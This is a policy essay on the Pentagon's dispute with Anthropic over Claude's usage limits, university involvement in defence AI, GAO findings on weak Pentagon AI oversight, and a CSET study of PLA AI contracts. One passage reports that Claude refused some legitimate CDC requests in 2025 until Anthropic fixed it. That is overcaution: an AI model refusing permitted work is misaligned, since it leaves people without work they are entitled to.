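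Some employees disagreed with their companies. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google's employees had persuaded the company to leave a contract in 2018, but this time it signed anyway.

### Leaving it to the elected government

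On this view, the president and the officials who answer to him should decide how to use a weapon or a tool, within the law, because voters can remove a president but not an executive like Dario Amodei. A supplier who objects should not sell. People who think poorly of Hegseth can still accept this argument, because a company's limits may be worse than the government's. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Few Ukrainians had wanted him to make that decision, whether or not he was right.

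Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument on operational grounds for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool, commanders cannot be sure the tool will work, and that nobody should have to phone a supplier in San Francisco during a missile attack.

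An official's promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes is weaker than it sounds, because officials set part of the legal limits themselves. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a Defense Department directive that the secretary can rewrite without Congress. Government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret, and the people affected rarely find out in time to sue.

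This position also does not justify what happened after the contract talks failed. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another provider. Banning contractors from doing other business with Anthropic added nothing to the government's control over its own weapons.

### Limits in the supplier's contract

The main argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows its product. Aircraft makers tell air forces how fast a plane can fly before its wings fail, and nobody calls that a veto over operations. Amodei similarly described his limits as advice based on how Anthropic's models behave and fail. A supplier can also act much faster than a legislature, and a buyer who finds the terms too strict can go elsewhere.

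That last point is also a weakness. If five companies sell equally good models and each independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, all five will refuse only about 3 percent of the time. In practice the chance is lower, because a company that refuses can see its rivals sign the same day. Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. Anthropic also couldn't check whether the Pentagon kept to the company's limits, so it had to trust even the customers who agreed to them.

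The comparison with aircraft makers fits only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on letting Claude choose targets. The claim that Claude is too unreliable to do this is technical, and the Pentagon could test it. The other limit concerns whether the government may conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens. That is a political question, and Amodei is no better placed to answer it than anyone else.

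### Limits in law

Congress could write the limits into a statute, which would apply to every supplier and to any model the government built for itself. No company would lose business by complying, and the limits would remain in force after a change of secretary or chief executive. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which no contract with a telephone company had done.

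The phone records programme also shows the weakness of relying on Congress. It ran for more than a decade under a legal interpretation that most members knew little about, and Congress did not stop it until two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the details. Laws made at that pace would lag behind AI models, which change every few months. A law on autonomous weapons would also have to define them without banning the automatic missile defences that warships have used for decades, and inspectors would struggle to see how classified units used a model.

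These difficulties are greater for weapons than for surveillance. A model's reliability at picking targets changes with each release, so a fixed legal limit would soon be too strict or too lax, and published testing standards would probably work better. The objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on how good the model is. Congress is therefore the natural body to enact Anthropic's surveillance limit, while the weapons limit depends on suppliers disclosing what their models can't do and testers checking. If the Pentagon is right that both uses are already prohibited, it should have little reason to oppose a law against them.

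### Whether speed needed unrestricted supply

Hegseth used the race framing to get the "any lawful use" term into contracts. He ordered it in a memo about a race, alongside the 30-day target for new models, and he seems to have reasoned that usage policies also slow soldiers down. Michael cited China directly when he defended the Pentagon's position with his hypersonic missile example. But when Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, they wrote about who commands the armed forces and about Anthropic's politics, and neither mentioned China or a race. The Washington judges who refused in April to suspend the designation stressed that the country was at war, referring to Iran.

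The missile example is the best evidence that a usage limit could cause a delay that matters. However, a contract could fix this with one clause exempting weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. A chatbot would also be an odd choice for aiming an interceptor.

The record since 2024 mostly counts against the claim that the military must buy AI without limits on its use in order to move quickly. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Manson and Eastland, and it was deployed there under a contract that included both limits. Commanders then used it in the war with Iran. The court record contains no example of a mission delayed by either limit. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, but he named no step the company took to stop it, and Amodei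 had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The closest thing to a delay happened at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous germs. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work, but a contract allowing any lawful use would not have prevented these refusals, because they came from the model itself.

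Enforcing the new rule took time. More than six months after the ban, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was still unfinished. Lauren Kahn of CSET had predicted that the removal would be "painful for all involved". Former service secretaries and a former defence secretary, Leon Panetta, who can hardly be accused of indifference to military strength, backed Anthropic in court.

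Pentagon officials can fairly reply that depending on one company for classified work was a weakness whatever its terms, and that a company that objected to future uses could have withheld its next model, leaving soldiers with an ageing one. These are good reasons to have several suppliers, as the department now does, and to sign contracts that guarantee updates. The department can do both without requiring every supplier to accept any lawful use.

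The Pentagon may also have made some companies warier of selling to it. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the measures would discourage companies from talking frankly with the government about how it should use their technology, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The largest companies don't seem to have been frightened off, since four of them signed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, so it can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Most of the start-ups that DIU tries to recruit can't, so a founder with one military contract now has a good reason not to raise doubts about how soldiers will use her product.

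## Universities in defence AI, and China's military-civil fusion

Companies sell the Pentagon most of its AI, but universities trained many of the people who build it and did much of the early science, often with military funding. Americans who want universities more involved in defence AI often point to China's military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing private firms and universities into military research and supply.

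### What universities contribute

Universities can work on ideas that won't be useful for decades. The Office of Naval Research supported the work behind the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the method companies still use to train neural networks. The method took about 25 years to become commercially important, and few investors would have waited that long.

Universities also train engineers. This may be their most useful contribution if Scharre and Ding are right that adoption matters more than invention, because every air base and supply depot needs people who understand the software. But more than half of the doctoral students in computing at American universities are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a security clearance, so moving research into classified buildings would shut them out.

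Universities also contribute by testing systems they aren't selling. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which eight teams' AI pilots fought simulated dogfights. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulation and ran the contest. The winning software then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five times out of five, though it always knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot doesn't.

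The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is one of about fifteen university centres that work for the armed forces under long-term contracts. The Pentagon can award these contracts without competition, and in return the centres promise to avoid conflicts of interest. The laboratory opened in 1942 to develop a fuze that set off a shell near an aircraft. It has thousands of full-time staff, many with security clearances, and works more like a defence contractor than a university department. It accounts for more than half of Johns Hopkins's research spending, so figures for "university research" can hide how much of the money goes to a few such centres.

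### Cyber Command's agents

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported to Congress on how the Pentagon oversees its AI. According to the report, *Artificial Intelligence*, officials knew of 378 AI projects across the department that February. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each. According to the Russian newspaper AiF, Cyber Command's project is a system of AI agents it is building with Johns Hopkins. The agents collect data from several sources and present it through one interface that runs on a large language model.

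Suppose an analyst notices a strange login on a military network. Without such a system, she might search the login records, a database of known attackers and a list of unrepaired machines one after another. With it, she could type one question, and the agents would search all three and the language model would write up the answer. This could save her an hour, but it could also mislead her, because a summary that leaves out a crucial record reads as smoothly as a complete one.

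Companies make better language models than universities do, so Johns Hopkins is presumably involved for other reasons. Its Applied Physics Laboratory, which probably does the work, has staff cleared to handle the command's data and no model of its own to sell.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials GAO surveyed said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's output after deployment. The news coverage gives only totals, so it is unclear how the Johns Hopkins project scored. Ten projects are also too few to represent all 378. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo was not a formal instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI"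 aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

The survey ran from June to August 2025, so Hegseth's January 2026 orders can't explain these gaps. The office that is supposed to close them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest while they restructured it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

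University testers could supply some of the missing expertise, but only if the Pentagon and its suppliers give them access. The Air Force told GAO that the data and algorithms in its suppliers' models were not transparent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's report. An academic with neither a clearance nor access to the model can do little about that.

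### Money since 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a 15 percent cap on what the Pentagon pays universities for the overheads of research grants, such as buildings, electricity and administration. If a laboratory spent $1 million on salaries and equipment and its university had negotiated an overhead rate of 55 percent, the Pentagon would have added $550,000 before the cap and $150,000 under it. Hegseth expected to save up to $900 million a year. Overheads also pay for secure storage and for the staff who check that researchers follow security rules, so the cap would have reduced funding for some of the work the Pentagon most wants. Universities sued, and a federal judge in Boston blocked the cap in June and struck it down in October.

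The Pentagon ended its social science programme in March 2025, cancelling 91 studies and saving about $30 million in the first year. The argument that speed deters China depends on what Chinese commanders believe about AI, which social scientists are most likely to find out.

Civilian science had a similar year. The White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, the main funder of academic computer science, by 57 percent for 2026, to $3.9 billion. Congress gave it about $8.75 billion, only slightly less than before. But the foundation had meanwhile cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, and a professor deciding whether to start a five-year project now has to consider that the funding might be cut off.

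Most of these cuts had domestic motives, such as hostility to diversity programmes and a wish to spend less. They still show how little the race framing protects research that is slow to produce results. The White House promised to win the AI race in the same summer that it defended a budget that would have cut the foundation's funding by more than half.

### What to ask of universities

The case for more open research is strongest on ideas and training. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed in 2021 that the US government double its spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Openness lets other scientists find mistakes and foreign students take part. China can read the results too, but Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American ones, and the country that trains more engineers is better placed to use published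 research.

Others want universities to do more classified work, because researchers who can see real sonar recordings or network attacks will build more useful tools than those who work with public substitutes. But these researchers can't publish most of what they find, and many of their students aren't allowed into the building where the work is done. Universities also sometimes change their minds about weapons work. After protests during the Vietnam War, MIT gave up its missile guidance laboratory, which became an independent organisation in 1973 and continued the missile work.

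Few professors can afford enough chips to study a large model, a separate problem that shared public computing would address. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation began piloting a national pool of computers, data and models that academics can apply to use, and the AI Action Plan recommended building on it. The pool is far too small to train a frontier model, but testing one takes much less computing power. Academics would mostly have to test open-weight models. The best of those are Chinese, so the work would at least help Americans learn what the PLA may be using.

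The remaining option is to leave the field to companies. This makes sense for frontier models, because a university could not keep up even with a generous grant. It works badly for testing, because a company gains little from publishing its own product's failures. Companies also depend on universities to educate the people they hire, which can take ten years.

These proposals compete for money more than they contradict one another. A university whose strength is teaching foreign students is a poor place for a large classified project, and openly published research is a poor way to study Cyber Command's weak points. The Pentagon's shortage of testers is a strong reason to fund independent testing first. That testing would need both cleared laboratories and academics who are free to publish.

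### The British version

Britain relies more on national bodies that universities share. The Alan Turing Institute, which the government and five universities founded in 2015, is the national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to put defence and national security first, and hinted that its future funding depended on this. The government had promised it £100 million over five years. Some staff complained to the charity regulator about how the institute was run, and its chief executive resigned in September.

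One minister could therefore redirect a national institute with a letter, which no American official could do to hundreds of separate universities. But researchers who had joined to work on health or the environment had little say, and some may leave. The Ministry of Defence's science laboratory has a gentler arrangement with a group led by the University of Exeter, which works on preparing military data for AI. Adoption of AI depends on this work, but it is dull and commercial labs have little reason to do it.

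Britain has also bought computers for its academics. Researchers can apply for time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025. It opened with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, while the largest company data centres have hundreds of thousands.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

China's leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. It roughly reverses Deng's aim by asking civilian firms and universities to help the armed forces and bring competition to an inefficient arms industry. Officials use the phrase less in public now, though their aims seem unchanged. Hu's officials studied how other countries, including the United States,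 did this, so Americans who copied fusion would partly be copying an adaptation of their own system.

The best public evidence on the results comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. These notices show who got the work, unlike the notices of what the PLA wants to buy, which CSET studied separately. A language model did much of the sorting here too, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

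The researchers found 1,560 winners and examined the 338 that won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They sorted the 338 by how each describes its own ownership. The number of contracts for state-owned companies below is an estimate from the study's totals and averages, and the values exclude contracts with no published price.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
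|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers and, as a group, won the most contracts. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But state-owned companies received 63 percent of the money. Of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, while only one company without reported state ownership, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20. The research institutes inside state-owned companies took $132.9 million, more than all 243 companies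 without reported state ownership combined.

A company that reports no state ownership may still be close to the state. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems, owned iFlytek Digital until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the new owners. A former engineer at a state aircraft company founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments made large investments in it. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown near Japan and Taiwan, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system.

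The contracts with published prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of China's military spending. The study covers no classified contracts, and state-owned companies that face little competition still get most major weapons contracts. The study therefore probably overstates how much of China's military AI comes from newcomers.

The awards also allow a rough estimate of growth, which the PLA's requests did not. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent, although the study gives 16. Their value rose by 12.5 percent. Both increases exceed the 7.2 percent growth in China's announced defence budget, but one year of small public contracts is weak evidence about the whole programme.

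### Chinese universities and American security rules

Universities won a good share of these contracts. The best known, the "Seven Sons of National Defence", work closely with the PLA and won 114. Northwestern Polytechnical University alone won 33, including one for almost $700,000 to design and test an algorithm. Among ordinary civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test drones.

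An Australian think tank rates Chinese universities by the risk that working with them will help the PLA. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not rated the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which is unrated, worked on navigation for swarms.

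American rules have tightened. After a House committee reported in 2024 that federal research money had reached scientists with close ties to China's defence sector, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. In 2025 the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation began requiring scientists who apply for grants to take research security training. The House also passed a measure that would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with institutions tied to China's government or military, but Congress left it out of the final defence act that December.

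Policy on students has been less consistent. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May 2025 that he would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields. Trump said in August that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

A blacklist of universities with known military ties would have missed several of the suppliers in the CSET study, and most of the companies and universities in the study are not under American sanctions. But a ban on working with any university that has a few PLA contracts would stop a lot of harmless research. If Chinese officials applied the same rule strictly, they would have to treat Johns Hopkins as a military university. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could damage American science, and want officials to decide on evidence about particular institutions.

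### Did military-civil fusion do this?

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the pattern they found. The newer suppliers emerged during a boom in Chinese technology that would have produced many drone and software companies anyway. Seventy-three of these companies were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was pressing for fusion and Chinese start-ups could raise money easily, so the timing fits both explanations. The study also includes no contracts from before 2023, so it can't show that newcomers' share has risen.

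The researchers suggest that state-owned companies face real competition, because all three types of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts they bid for. This is weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three best bids and the researchers sorted only suppliers that had won at least twice. A company that bid ten times and always lost therefore doesn't lower its group's win rate.

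These figures do little to support the case for central direction. Beijing did change its rules to let civilian firms bid, and that may have mattered a great deal. But most of the money still goes to the companies it controls most directly, which fusion was supposed to shake up. The figures do not show open competition succeeding either, since newcomers mostly get small jobs. The result resembles the American system, where a few large contractors dominate the Pentagon's spending while start-ups compete for prototypes.

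Small public contracts may be the most useful thing to copy from China, because they let a young company or a university department try for military work without first becoming a defence contractor. The Defense Innovation Unit already does something similar without needing the power to compel anyone. Whether the Chinese contracts produce better weapons is unknown, because award notices record who won the work but not whether soldiers used the result.
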